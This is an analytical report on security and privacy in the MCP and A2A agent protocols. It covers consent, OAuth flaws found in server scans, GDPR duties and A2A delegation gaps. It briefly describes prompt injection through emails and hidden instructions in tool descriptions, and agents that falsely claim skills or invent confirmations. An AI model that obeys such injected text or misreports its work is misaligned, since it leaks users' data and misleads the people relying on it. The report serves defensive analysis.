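### What the user gets to approve

From early on, the specification's principles have required a host to get the user's explicit consent before exposing data to a server or calling a tool. The current version acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce these principles, according to the trade publication TechInformed. A server receives a request but cannot detect what happened on the user's screen.

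The detailed rules on tools are weaker than the principles. A person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call. Applications SHOULD show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and ask for confirmation. They SHOULD also show the user any data before sending it, so that private data does not leak by accident. This is sensible advice, but builders can decline it, and the same page leaves the design of the interaction open. If the assistant asks Ines to confirm forty mail searches, she will soon stop reading the prompts. Clicking without reading may also fall short of the human oversight that some laws on automated decisions require.

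The rule on tool annotations is firmer. A server uses these labels to describe its own tools, for example as read-only or destructive. Clients MUST treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. This is right, because a dishonest server can label a destructive tool harmless. The free-text description that helps the model choose a tool deserves the same caution, because it comes from the same source.

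Even honest labels can miss some risks. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers argued that risk belongs to the whole session, not to any single server, because users combine tools from several sources. Ines's mail server reads both private data and text from strangers, and the travel server can send information out of the firm. Each of these three properties is acceptable alone, but together they allow a stranger's email to influence what information leaves the firm. The post discusses a reader's suggestion that tools be labeled for these properties and that the host never allow all three in one run without a check. That would address a version of the adversarial composition that worries Yao and colleagues, but only if the host enforces the rule and has reason to believe the labels.

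A user's consent must also apply only to the client they approved. The travel company's server, which connects the assistant to the booking service, may use one fixed identifier there for all its clients. A user's approval of one client could then count as approval of another. Such intermediaries MUST keep a list of the clients each user has approved. Before they contact the outside service, they must show a consent page with the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the tokens.

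How much Ines approves at once depends largely on the server. A client SHOULD request only the scopes it needs, but if the server does not name them, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. The security guidance warns builders not to publish every scope they have, but if a builder does so anyway, users will face one very broad request. When the assistant later needs a new scope, it SHOULD request the old ones again as well, so that it does not lose a permission halfway through a job. The token therefore tends to gain permissions over time. A firm with a duty of data minimisation has to look at the scope list itself.

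A change in July 2026 clearly helps users by requiring servers to ask for input only while they are working on a request from the client. Earlier versions only recommended this. In announcing the release candidate, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project wrote that a user "is never prompted out of nowhere". A server can use such a prompt to confirm a charge or a deletion, but it still cannot verify that a person answered. The maintainers list proof of human presence as a topic under discussion.

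### Installing a local server with one click

A local server is a program with the same privileges as the client that starts it. Some clients let people install one by clicking a link, and the specification originally had no rules for this, so a link could run a command that the user had never seen. The project later adopted the rules proposed in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025). Before running anything, the client MUST display the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for explicit approval. Two popular programming tools, Visual Studio Code and Cursor, already had similar dialogs.

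This is one of the few places where MCP strictly requires a user's approval, and it prevents compliant clients from running commands the user hasn't seen. Delimarsky lists the remaining risks, including users who approve a malicious command despite the warning and malicious commands that look legitimate. Ines could read every word of such a command and still not understand what it does. Running the server in a sandbox would protect her even if she knew nothing about command lines, but MCP only recommends this, as a SHOULD.

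### When the employer approves instead

A company with five hundred employees and twenty tool servers may not want ten thousand separate consent screens. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension that the project declared stable in 2026, lets an administrator decide which servers employees may use. The administrator does this through the company's identity provider, the system employees use to log in to their work applications. When Ines logs in, the identity provider gives her assistant a signed statement about her. The assistant exchanges the statement for an access token at the tool server's authorization server, so her tools are connected without her having to approve each one.

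Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), from a company that sells login services, describes the underlying approach as a shift of authorization from the individual to the organisation. In data protection terms, this often better reflects who is responsible. Ines's firm, as controller, will have to answer for the choice of travel company, so it makes sense for the firm to choose and to be able to withdraw that choice in one place. The disadvantage is that Ines no longer sees a screen telling her which service is about to read her mail (the customer in Hamburg sees no screen under either arrangement), so her firm has to tell her some other way.

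The extension still begins with an employee logging in. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, last updated on 16 November, says that the protocol's authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time". If an airline cancels Ines's flight at three in the morning, the assistant may have to act while she is asleep. The maintainers say that existing servers get around this with pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens, which let a client obtain new access tokens without asking again. They plan to give agents their own identities, let an agent pass narrower authority to its helpers, and tie tokens to a secret key so that a thief cannot use a stolen token without the key. The roadmap describes these plans as current thinking, not firm commitments.

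### What stateless requests change for access and records

Until July 2026, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server could assign a session identifier for later messages to refer to. The new version removes both. Every request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The main aim was to make servers easier to scale, since any copy of a server can now answer any request, but the change also affects who can see what information.

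Builders had been tempted to treat session identifiers as proof of who was calling, which the security guidance forbids. That risk is gone, but they could make a similar mistake with the references that servers now use to remember things such as a half-finished hotel booking. The server returns a reference, and the model sends it back with the next call. The server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the reference. On a server without a login, anyone who has the reference can get the booking. The guidance asks builders to make such references hard to guess and to let them expire.

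A server may also tailor its list of tools to the caller's token. If Ines has allowed only reading, the mail server can leave "send message" off the list, so the tool never appears in the model's input. This is close to what Yao and colleagues call a baked-in limit, provided that the server also refuses any call to the unlisted tool.

Each web request now shows the method and the name of the tool in its headers, the lines that precede the content. A gateway between the assistant and its servers is therefore a good place for firms to keep records, because it can log or block calls to a particular tool without opening the messages. Ines's firm could, for example, let the assistant search for hotels but stop it from booking them. The headers also create a privacy risk, because servers can have selected details of a request copied into them, where every intermediary can read them. The rule against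 copying personal data is only a recommendation (SHOULD NOT). The log may not reliably identify the client either, since including the client's name in each request is recommended but not required, and the client chooses the name itself. None of these standard fields gives the reason for a call.

The new caching rules affect where copies of data may be stored. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, results that list tools or return the content of a resource, such as a file, must now include a freshness time, in milliseconds, and a cache scope, either "public" or "private". The scope determines whether shared intermediaries may keep a copy, so a server that marked Ines's itinerary "public" by mistake would permit a shared cache to store it. The freshness time is only a hint about when to fetch the result again. It does not require anyone to delete the old copy, so a firm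 with a retention limit needs a separate rule for its caches.

The same version deprecates Logging, which let a server send log messages to the client through MCP. The maintainers recommend that local servers write to the machine's standard error output instead, and that other servers use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. The Model Context Protocol proposal that deprecated Logging says it was one of the three features with the weakest ratio of adoption to complexity, so few firms can have depended on it for an audit trail. The July version also documents how to attach a shared tracking number to a request, so that the assistant's firm, the travel company and the booking service could match up their separate logs. But this is a convention, and it helps only if all three keep logs and are willing to share them, which the assistant's firm will have to secure by contract.

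Roots, also deprecated, let a client tell a local server which folders to work in. Builders should now pass the folders in a tool call or in the server's settings. Removing roots weakens security only slightly, because naming a folder did not block access to other folders. A program with Ines's privileges can open whatever she can unless the operating system or a sandbox prevents it.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance published in May, shortly before the July release, describes gaps that must be closed before anyone can use MCP with confidence in security-critical settings. According to TechInformed, the agency cites poor approval workflows and limited audit logging, and attributes much of the risk to how people implement the protocol. The July version improves the tools for approvals and logging, but implementers remain about as free to ignore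 them as before.

### Who governs MCP, and how weak options leave it

Anthropic ran MCP at first. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project announced formal governance in July 2025, and late that year Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation to keep it neutral between vendors. A group of Core Maintainers holds day-to-day authority, and the Lead Maintainers can veto its decisions. Anyone who wants to change the protocol must write a Specification Enhancement Proposal and get a working group or the Core Maintainers to sponsor it. An earlier 2026 roadmap identified the requirement for full Core Maintainer review of every proposal as a bottleneck, and proposed letting trusted working groups accept some proposals themselves.

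Under a policy the Model Context Protocol project adopted in 2026, a deprecated feature must stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the release of the version that first marks it as deprecated. The Core Maintainers may then remove it in the next version. The project's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest date on which a new version may drop dynamic registration. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, which is too early, and the one after that is due in September. Builders will therefore be able to use this weaker method for about 22 months after the project first demoted it, and possibly much longer, because the maintainers do not have to remove it at the first opportunity.

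If a feature has a security flaw that can't be fixed in place, and the flaw is either published or already being exploited, the maintainers can shorten the wait before removal to ninety days. Dynamic registration is more a poor design than an emergency of that kind, so it will probably remain for the full period.

There is a good reason for the delay. The maintainers added message batching in March 2025 and removed it in June without notice, and developers cannot plan around a protocol that changes like that. If dynamic registration were removed as suddenly, clients would be unable to connect to servers that still relied on it. Some users would paste in long-lived keys instead, which would be worse. However, large companies told the maintainers that supporting old versions forever was "corrosive tech debt".

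Features can keep working after they are removed from the specification. Software kits may continue to support older versions, and a server that nobody updates will keep its old rules. The main official kits must mark deprecated features for developers and should warn when a program uses one, but a developer who writes an implementation from scratch gets no warning through the protocol itself. The Model Context Protocol policy also states that the project has no shared data on which features people use, so the maintainers can set a date for retiring a weak option without knowing how many servers still depend on it. Outsiders such as Zhou and colleagues have had to count them.

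## What a study of 7,973 MCP servers found

In their May 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues counted the live MCP servers that let anybody use their tools. They also examined the login process of 119 servers in detail and found at least one flaw in each. Those 119 are a small group chosen for one design feature, so this result is much weaker evidence about MCP as a whole than the count, which covers a large and mixed population.

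### How the researchers found the servers

There is no complete directory of MCP servers, so Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines rather than web pages. They looked for traces of MCP in servers' replies, such as the names of the protocol's standard commands, and filtered out ordinary websites. This gave them 28,715 candidates, each a unique combination of IP address and port. A script then sent every candidate the message that opens an MCP connection, and 7,973 replied in the correct form.

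Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found one false positive, a service that answered like an MCP server but had no usable tools. The true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%, or some 400 servers, which would not change the overall findings.

The number of servers the search missed is harder to determine. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed servers on private networks, behind firewalls or behind content delivery networks, which relay traffic between a site and its visitors. The last group could be large. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) took servers from two public directories instead and found that 65 of the 76 reachable ones were on the network of Cloudflare, a content delivery provider.

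The 7,973 are also addresses, not organisations, so a company that runs thirty open copies of the same program could count thirty times. When the researchers later looked closely at 1,118 of these addresses, they found that 387 were duplicates, such as several copies of one server.

### Servers without a login

Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) required no authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or key. A static key can suit a developer who is the only user of a server, but it is a poor fit for Ines's mailbox because it provides no standard way for her to log in, see what access the assistant is requesting and approve it.

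Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, so the 40.55% figure does not measure how many servers put somebody's data at risk. The paper does not give the sample size, so nobody can calculate a rate of harmful exposure from the sample.

*The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, comes closer to such a rate. Wiz found that about 70% of the exposed servers it studied gave anonymous callers their full list of tools, about 42% returned real data when someone called a tool, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system behind the server. Wiz sells protection against this problem and does not state how many servers the percentages are based on. But it notes that many servers allow anonymous access on purpose, and that this is harmless if there is nothing sensitive to reach.

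The names of tools give some idea of what open servers offer. In *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), Censys classified 12,520 services that its scanners had found by 28 April. It counted 1,056 that appeared to offer direct access to databases and 687 that appeared to control a computer system. Censys did not run the tools, so some may not have worked. It also warns that one server, which seemed to publish a company's production passwords, was most likely a decoy or a test. Of the services, 42.6% had exactly the same tools as at least one other, which suggests that many were copies of the same software.

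### The customer database

One open server that Zhou and colleagues examined did hold real data. It was part of a customer relationship management system, which a company uses to record its customers' details, purchases and complaints. The company had intended the server for internal use but had mistakenly left it without a login. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 internal records, including customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the exposure and obtained a CVE identifier, which is used to catalogue publicly known security flaws.

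Zhou and colleagues do not name the company or its country. If the GDPR applies to the company, the exposure falls under the security duty in Article 32, which requires technical and organisational measures appropriate to the risk and lists unauthorised access to personal data among the risks to consider. Unlike Article 25, Article 32 also binds processors, so a contractor that ran the server for the company would have its own security duty.

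Article 25 also requires default settings that prevent personal data from becoming accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. An open server on the internet makes the data accessible in this way. Once the company learned that outsiders had reached the records, it would have to consider notifying its data protection authority, normally within 72 hours, and perhaps the customers as well.

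The company might struggle to tell either of them what had happened. Wiz explains that this kind of server queries the database with its own stored credentials, no matter who is calling. A stranger's request looks much the same as an employee's, and no failed logins set off an alarm. Unless the server keeps a useful log of its callers, the company can't find out who read which records.

### From 2,428 OAuth servers to 119

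Zhou and colleagues devoted the rest of their study to servers with OAuth, because these connect agents to people's accounts. To test many servers without arranging access to each by hand, they kept only those that advertised dynamic client registration, which is automatic. That left 1,118 of the 2,428.

They then removed the 387 duplicates and 32 servers that needed no login. A further 50 didn't support the registration they advertised, 207 failed to connect or run properly, and 316 had company access controls that blocked the researchers. Seven more completed the login without any action by a user, so there was no full process to test. The remaining 119 are about 5% of the OAuth servers.

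The researchers connected to these servers with a widely used programming tool, Visual Studio Code with Copilot, and recorded the login traffic. Their software reconstructed each login and flagged 379 possible flaws. Some checks only required reading the traffic, while others required sending the server an altered request. For one type of flaw, a person had to check what the consent page showed the user. The researchers then reviewed every alert by hand, confirming 325 flaws and rejecting 54. The paper's counts for the nine types of flaw add up to 335 rather than 325, without explanation. The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's.

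### Which guarantees failed

Zhou and colleagues sort the nine types into four categories, and 39 of the 119 servers appeared in at least three of them.

| Category | Guarantee that fails | Servers, out of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic client registration | The server has grounds to trust a new client and the address that will receive its login codes | 115 (96.6%) |
| Open client environments | Only the program that began a login can finish it, and the user can see where the code will go | 102 (85.7%) |
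| Common OAuth errors | A code goes only to the registered address, works once and belongs to the login that the user started | 34 (28.6%) |
| Delegated authorization | Protections at the first login also hold at the service behind it | 18 (15.1%) |

Nearly all the registration flaws let an anonymous client register any return address. This flaw appeared on 114 servers. Twelve servers accepted clients that had never registered.

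The second category exists because most MCP clients run on users' own computers, where they can't keep a long-term secret, so they depend on PKCE, which uses a one-time secret. But 81 servers accepted logins without PKCE or with a weaker form that provides little protection. A client can't fix this by always using PKCE, because the protection works only if the server rejects logins without it. On 72 servers, the consent page did not show the user where the authorization code would go.

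In delegated authorization, a server logs the user in to another service behind it, as the travel company's server might do with the booking service. Only 81 of the 119 servers worked this way, so the 15.1% rate across all 119 understates the problem; among those 81, the rate is 22%. Twelve servers used PKCE for the first login but not the second. Seven relied on routing information that an outsider could have altered in transit.

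The ordinary OAuth errors are not specific to MCP. The most common, on 28 servers, was failing to check the redirect URI strictly.

Many of these flaws could let an attacker take over a user's session and read or change whatever the linked account contains. One affected server let an AI tool create, edit and delete documents in a workspace. The typical attack requires a user to approve a login someone else set up, so these servers are not open in the way the customer database was. The flaws are still serious, and Zhou and colleagues obtained nine CVE identifiers, seven of them for the flaw that lets a client register any return address.

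### How far the 96.6% carries

The rate for registration flaws comes from a sample of servers chosen because they support dynamic registration. The most common flaw, an unchecked return address at registration, cannot occur without dynamic registration, and only 46% of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised support for it. The share of all OAuth servers with this flaw therefore lies between 5%, if the 114 confirmed cases are the only ones, and 46%, if every server that advertises dynamic registration has the flaw. Even the upper figure is less than half of 96.6%.

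Zhou and colleagues make this mistake themselves at one point. They observe that all 1,118 of their OAuth servers advertise dynamic registration and take this as a sign that developers use it by default, but they had selected those servers because they advertised it. Their figure of 46% is better evidence, and it still shows that the method was common.

The flaws in PKCE and consent pages can occur on any OAuth server, so those rates may apply more widely, but the 119 are not a random sample. The 316 servers behind company access controls had passed at least one security test that the others hadn't, so leaving them out may have made the results look worse.

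Finding a flaw on every server is also close to an earlier result for ordinary OAuth providers. In OAuch, a study cited by Zhou and colleagues, 97 out of 100 providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attempts to get around PKCE succeeded against 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. This long-standing problem seems to have carried over to MCP and become worse in some respects.

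Zhou and colleagues partly blame how quickly the specification changed, and suspect that many developers implemented only as much of OAuth as they needed to make connections work. This is plausible, but they did not compare servers built under different versions. The case for their proposed remedies is stronger. If every server required the strong form of PKCE, the flaw on those 81 servers would disappear. They also want restrictions on return addresses to become a MUST, and recommend client metadata documents in place of dynamic registration, which MCP's maintainers have since deprecated.

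### Why other counts differ

Earlier scans found far fewer servers, and nearly all of them were open. Goldberg, of the security company Knostic, found 1,862 exposed servers in 2025 and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 listed their tools without requiring a login. Trend Micro's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reports 492 servers without basic protection in July 2025 and 1,467 a few months later.

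Each team searched differently, so these figures are not evidence that security improved between 2025 and 2026. A scanner that identifies MCP servers by their replies to an unknown client will tend to miss servers that don't reply to unknown clients. This could also affect Zhou and colleagues' figure, since they kept only candidates that gave a valid reply to the opening message.

Growth figures have a similar weakness. Censys's count rose from 12,520 services to more than 21,000 in eight days, but it had started collecting the data only on 24 April, so its scanners were probably still finding services that already existed. Wiz's figure rose too. In April, it reported that 5% of cloud environments exposed at least one MCP server, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its later page gives about one in six, but only among environments that use MCP, which are roughly 13% of the total. Neither source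 makes clear whether Wiz counted the same way both times.

The scans also found different MCP versions in use. Censys found 89.4% of services on the March 2025 version and fewer than 2% on the two that followed. Wiz found nearly all the servers in its scan on the original version, which had no rules on authentication. A client and a server negotiate the version when they connect, so these results may depend on which version each scanner proposed. Neither result reliably shows how many servers could follow the newer access rules.

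Sohail's results suggest that the choice of hosting platform affects whether a server requires a login. Of the 56 reachable servers on Smithery, a commercial hosting platform, 53 required one and the other three failed to connect properly. Among the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, only 10 required a login, and seven were open. Smithery handles OAuth at a gateway in front of its customers' servers, so builders there get a login without setting one up. A hosting company can thus supply a default that the protocol lacks. However, the sample is small, and builders who care about security may be more likely to choose such a platform.

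A login also makes a server harder for outsiders to vet. Sohail could check only seven of the 76 servers for tool descriptions containing hidden instructions to the language model. All seven passed, but that is weak evidence about the rest. Ines's firm will probably need an account to inspect the travel company's tools before using them.

### What the tools can do

A missing login matters more when the tools behind it can change things. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP server projects created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein used a language model to sort the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act, for example by sending an email or editing a file. Human experts checked samples of the labels and agreed with 81% of those they checked.

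Over the 16 months, tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, although they make up only 36% of all tools. Downloads shifted especially toward tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The number of servers able to make payments also grew, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and those figures count installations rather than use. If a server has one tool that reads data and another that takes actions, each installation counts towards both, even if the user never uses the second. The figures also leave out remotely hosted servers, the kind Zhou and colleagues studied, because nobody has to download them. The two studies therefore can't be combined to estimate how many open servers let a stranger take actions. Stein's results do suggest that an agent's mistakes, or an intruder's access,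 can now do more damage than when most downloaded tools only read data.

Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* examines source code rather than live servers, and estimates that between 3.1% and 8.6% of more than 19,000 repositories contain exploitable flaws. This is far below the rate for Zhou and colleagues' 119 servers, but the two rates cover different problems, since a server whose code has no such flaws can still be put online without a login.

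### Measurements from July 2026

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) comes close to repeating the study. Padilla, an independent security researcher, drew candidates from eleven sources and scanned them four times between 15 and 24 July 2026. The scans confirmed 640 different servers. Of the 414 that went through a full set of security tests, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth.

That figure isn't directly comparable with Zhou and colleagues' 40.55%, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. Counting every server without OAuth would raise Zhou and colleagues' figure to 69.55%. Padilla also left out servers that demanded a login at the start, which raises the share without OAuth. The closest match to the 40.55% comes from the third scan, in which 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credentials. This lower figure is not good evidence of progress, because the two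 studies' search methods differ so much.

Three days after that third scan, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared. Padilla concludes that many developers put servers online briefly, without a security review. The scanning itself may explain some of the change, because the number of confirmed servers had more than tripled in the three days before. If servers come and go this quickly, a firm can't rely on a check it made last month, and a researcher who finds a flaw may have no one to warn.

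Padilla's last scan took place four days before the current version of MCP came out. Sohail's paper appeared in September, but it reports measurements from June 2025. So none of these counts can show whether the July 2026 rules have made deployed servers safer.

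## How A2A handles delegation between organisations

Scans of live MCP servers show how people build with that protocol, but the most detailed evidence on A2A concerns its rules. Lotfi and colleagues found eleven weaknesses that leave agents exposed to one another even when they all follow every rule. Some of these matter especially because A2A connects different organisations, and a company that sends personal data to a remote agent usually can't see what happens to the data.

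### One flight in six stages

Lotfi and colleagues divide an A2A interaction into six stages. Ines's flight would go through them like this:

1. Discovery: The assistant fetches the Agent Card, a file in which the airline's agent describes itself. The card gives the agent's name, web address and skills, and can list the ways to log in.
2. Authentication: The assistant obtains credentials outside A2A, for example through OAuth, and attaches them to every request. The airline's agent MUST check each request against its own declared requirements.
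3. Initiation: The assistant asks for one seat from Porto to Hamburg, arriving before noon. The agent can answer with a single message, which ends the exchange, or open a task with its own identifier.
4. Execution: The agent works on the task. The assistant can ask for updates, keep a connection open to receive them, or leave a web address where the agent can send them.
5. Interruption: If the agent lacks something, it pauses the task and asks for more information or for authorization. It continues once it has an answer, and it can pause any number of times.
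6. Termination: The task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The result, here the ticket, arrives as an "artifact".

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* illustrates the fifth stage with a client that asks only to book a flight, so the agent has to ask for the origin and destination. This is convenient, but it means Ines's firm can't list in advance all the data the airline's agent will request. The assistant has to decide during the task whether a question about her date of birth or health needs an answer.

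A finished task accepts no more messages. If Ines later wants an aisle seat, the assistant opens a new task and can link it to the old one with a context identifier. According to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, a context groups related tasks and messages, and an agent built on a language model can use it to manage the model's memory.

### What an Agent Card proves

The airline writes its own Agent Card. Each skill on it must have a name, a description and some tags, all in free text, and the specification calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". Nobody has to test whether the agent can do what its card advertises. The field that names the company behind the agent is optional.

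So is the signature. The airline signs its card by converting it to a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and then signing those bytes with a secret key. The assistant checks the signature with the matching public key to detect any change made to the card after signing. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for builders, Ghumare (2026) urges clients to make this check because an unverified card is "a URL a stranger chose for you".

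A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key published this card. Ghumare points out that the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. An impostor can sign its own card with its own key, and an honest company can sign a card that exaggerates its agent's skills. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) says signed cards provide "cryptographic identity verification", but this works only if the client already knows whose key it is.

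The card can also set separate login requirements for each skill, so the airline could let anyone search for flights but require stronger credentials to book them. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from another Linux Foundation project, warns against giving an agent one broad credential for many small and varied tasks, because the agent can then access far more than any one task needs.

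### Identity stops at the next agent

A2A checks identity on each connection separately, and its messages have no standard field for the user on whose behalf an agent is acting. Suppose the airline's agent passes Ines's wheelchair request to the company that assists passengers at Hamburg airport. That company's agent can tell that the request came from the airline, but A2A gives it no verified link to Ines or her firm. Her firm also does not learn through A2A that the assistance company exists.

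The identifiers don't help much in following one booking through the chain. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* explains that in agent networks built with MuleSoft's software, each intermediary creates new task and context identifiers for the requests it receives, so somebody has to record which identifiers belong together. Microsoft (2026) describes putting user and session identifiers in a message's metadata, which can hold any extra information. But that is a convention between developers, and the next company's agent may not support it.

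Authorization requests travel back along the same chain. If the assistance company's agent needs permission, it pauses its task. The airline's agent can then pause its own task and pass the request back to the assistant, which can do the same and ask Ines. According to Ghumare, pausing a task doesn't authorize anything by itself, and credentials should go directly to the agent that needs them, since every agent in between could otherwise read them. This is sound advice, but Ines can follow it only if she knows which agent needs the credentials.

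### Why remote agents are opaque

The Agentic AI Foundation explains that remote agents are opaque, so the assistant knows the airline's agent only through its card, the task's identifier and states, and whatever the agent sends back. Version 0.2.1 of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, from May 2025, already described agents as potentially opaque.

One reason for this opacity is that it lets agents from different vendors work together, even if their developers used completely different software. The airline can also replace its booking system without telling every partner. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* adds that opacity helps protect intellectual property and data privacy. An airline would not want a customer's assistant, perhaps built by a competitor, to read its pricing rules. Its agent may also store data about other passengers that Ines's firm should not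 see. Likewise, the assistant can book a flight without giving the airline access to Ines's mailbox.

An agent's opacity protects only the data that stays inside it. Once the assistant has sent Ines's date of birth, the receiving agent's opacity prevents her firm from seeing who uses it and for what. Lotfi and colleagues contrast this with MCP, where they say the host fully controls the servers. That overstates the host's control, since a remote tool server such as the travel company's can also pass data on unseen. But A2A is designed specifically for handing work to independent parties.

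### Versions and governance

A2A reached its first stable version less than a year after its launch. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) and Ghumare's guide cover most of its history.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Google launches A2A |
| June 2025 | Google donates it to the Linux Foundation |
| July 2025 | Version 0.3 changes the standard address of the Agent Card; this version also introduces card signatures |
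| August 2025 | IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merges into A2A |
| March 2026 | Version 1.0, the first stable one, sets out exactly how to sign a card and check the signature |
| August 2026 | A2A moves to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP |

More than 150 organisations support A2A, though they may not all use it. Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant, Celia, to agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect to phone assistants in this way.

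A2A version 1.0 changed the message format so much that programs written for version 0.3 could no longer read it. The JavaScript software development kit did not fully support version 1.0 until 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was final. A security fix that changes the message format could take as long to reach developers, and longer to reach agents already in use.

### How Lotfi and colleagues tested the rules

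For their September 2026 study, Lotfi and colleagues built A2ABreak, a program that uses language models to analyse the A2A specification. It converted version 1.0.0 into 929 statements and checked each against the original text. Only 283 described a state that an interaction can be in or a transition from one state to another. The program used these to build a finite-state machine, which is a map of the states and the permitted transitions between them. After the program merged duplicates, the map had 37 states and 76 transitions.

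A2ABreak then searched the map for weaknesses. A weakness was a series of permitted steps that violated a security goal stated in the specification and that no rule prevented. For each one, the program also had to identify the missing mechanism and confirm that it did not appear elsewhere in the text.

The study assumes "full compliance", meaning that every party satisfies every MUST and SHOULD and turns on every optional safeguard, including card signatures. This is far stricter than the security default. An unsigned card, for example, is not one of the eleven weaknesses, because a fully compliant airline would have signed it. Even the attackers are fully compliant. They log in properly and send only messages the protocol allows.

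This assumption separates a gap in the specification from a bug. If the airline's programmers forget a check that the specification requires, that is a bug they can fix and other airlines may not have. But if the specification never required the check, any airline can follow it perfectly and still lack the protection. A careful builder can add the check anyway, so the study doesn't show that every A2A agent is vulnerable, only that Ines's firm can't assume an agent has the protection just because it complies with A2A.

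Over five runs, A2ABreak produced 17 different candidate weaknesses and rejected one itself. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented them. Precision, the share of distinct candidates that were right, is 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. This measures the program's reliability before human review, not the accuracy of the 11 published weaknesses.

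The F1 score of 84.6% is harder to interpret. It combines precision *P* with recall *R*, the share of all real weaknesses that the program found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With a precision of 73.3%, A2ABreak's F1 score is 84.6% only if its recall is 100%. But the researchers reviewed only the candidates that A2ABreak proposed, and nobody has a complete list of A2A's weaknesses to compare them with, so the score doesn't establish that A2ABreak found every weakness.

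The program may well have missed some of A2A's transitions. In a test on 14 other protocols, it found an average of 70% of the transitions in the reference maps. It also produced many that were not in those maps, partly because it recorded more detail. Building a map still seems to help. When the researchers gave a language model only the A2A specification, it proposed nine weaknesses in two runs, but none passed the checks, and existing rules ruled out most of them.

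### Three missing guarantees

The eleven weaknesses affect four of the six stages: two are in discovery, one in initiation, four in execution and four in interruption. Lotfi and colleagues describe three of them in detail and built small formal models of those three. A checking program found violations in the models despite A2A's existing protections, but none once the researchers added their proposed safeguard.

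A2A requires servers to limit access to a task to clients with permission, but has no equivalent rule for the conversation context that connects several tasks. One customer of the airline's agent could therefore learn from, or influence, what the agent remembers about another. A2A also has a general requirement that servers refuse clients without permission, but Lotfi and colleagues don't accept a general instruction like this as a substitute for a specific rule. I think they are right, even if A2A deliberately leaves authorization to builders, because the specification explicitly allows clients to start new tasks in an existing context without mentioning whose context it is.

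The protocol also does not guarantee that agents pass the original user's identity along a delegation chain. When a request for authorization comes back to Ines, neither she nor the service that issues the credentials can verify which agent made it. An agent in the middle could keep credentials meant for another. Lotfi and colleagues suggest a signed record of who started the chain and who passed the task on, one of several proposals for carrying identity across agents.

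Finally, nothing proves that an agent has the skills it claims. The assistant could send medical details to an agent that advertises help for disabled travellers but offers none, and then receive an invented confirmation. The researchers propose that independent parties vouch for agents' skills, and that clients check for this endorsement before delegating sensitive tasks. An agent could still behave differently after passing the check.

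Some of the three gaps are easier for builders to close than others. The airline can tie each context to the customer who created it on its own. For verified identity, every agent has to pass the identity on to the next, so if one drops it, none of the later agents receive it. Proof of skills needs a third party that both sides trust, and A2A does not yet have even a standard registry of agents.

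### The maintainers' response

Lotfi and colleagues told A2A's maintainers about the gaps they consider most severe, which are in context ownership and identity. The project's Technical Steering Committee responded and is working with them on changes to the specification, but Lotfi and colleagues do not say which changes the committee has accepted. Version 1.0 was still current on 1 September 2026, according to Ghumare's guide, and the project does not appear to have released a later version since.

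Some improvements have come through software instead. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) reports that the Java software kit now has an interface for checking which user may access which task. This makes an existing rule in the specification easier to follow, but it doesn't add one for contexts. The roadmap the Linux Foundation published in April includes work on registries and security best practices. Best practices would help builders who are willing to follow them, but Ines's firm could not rely on the others to do so.

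### Knowing who receives the data

Under the GDPR, Ines's firm must tell people which recipients get their data, or at least which categories of recipients. If somebody has their data erased, the firm must also tell each recipient about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. To do that, it needs to know where the data went.

A firm may not know that its assistant uses A2A. Data Protection Report's *The biggest AI privacy problems no one is talking about* (2025), a legal blog's analysis, warns that a company's agent may pass personal information to third parties invisibly and is unlikely to disclose when it uses the protocol. The firm can fix this lack of visibility itself by requiring its supplier to log every remote agent the assistant contacts and by approving those agents in advance.

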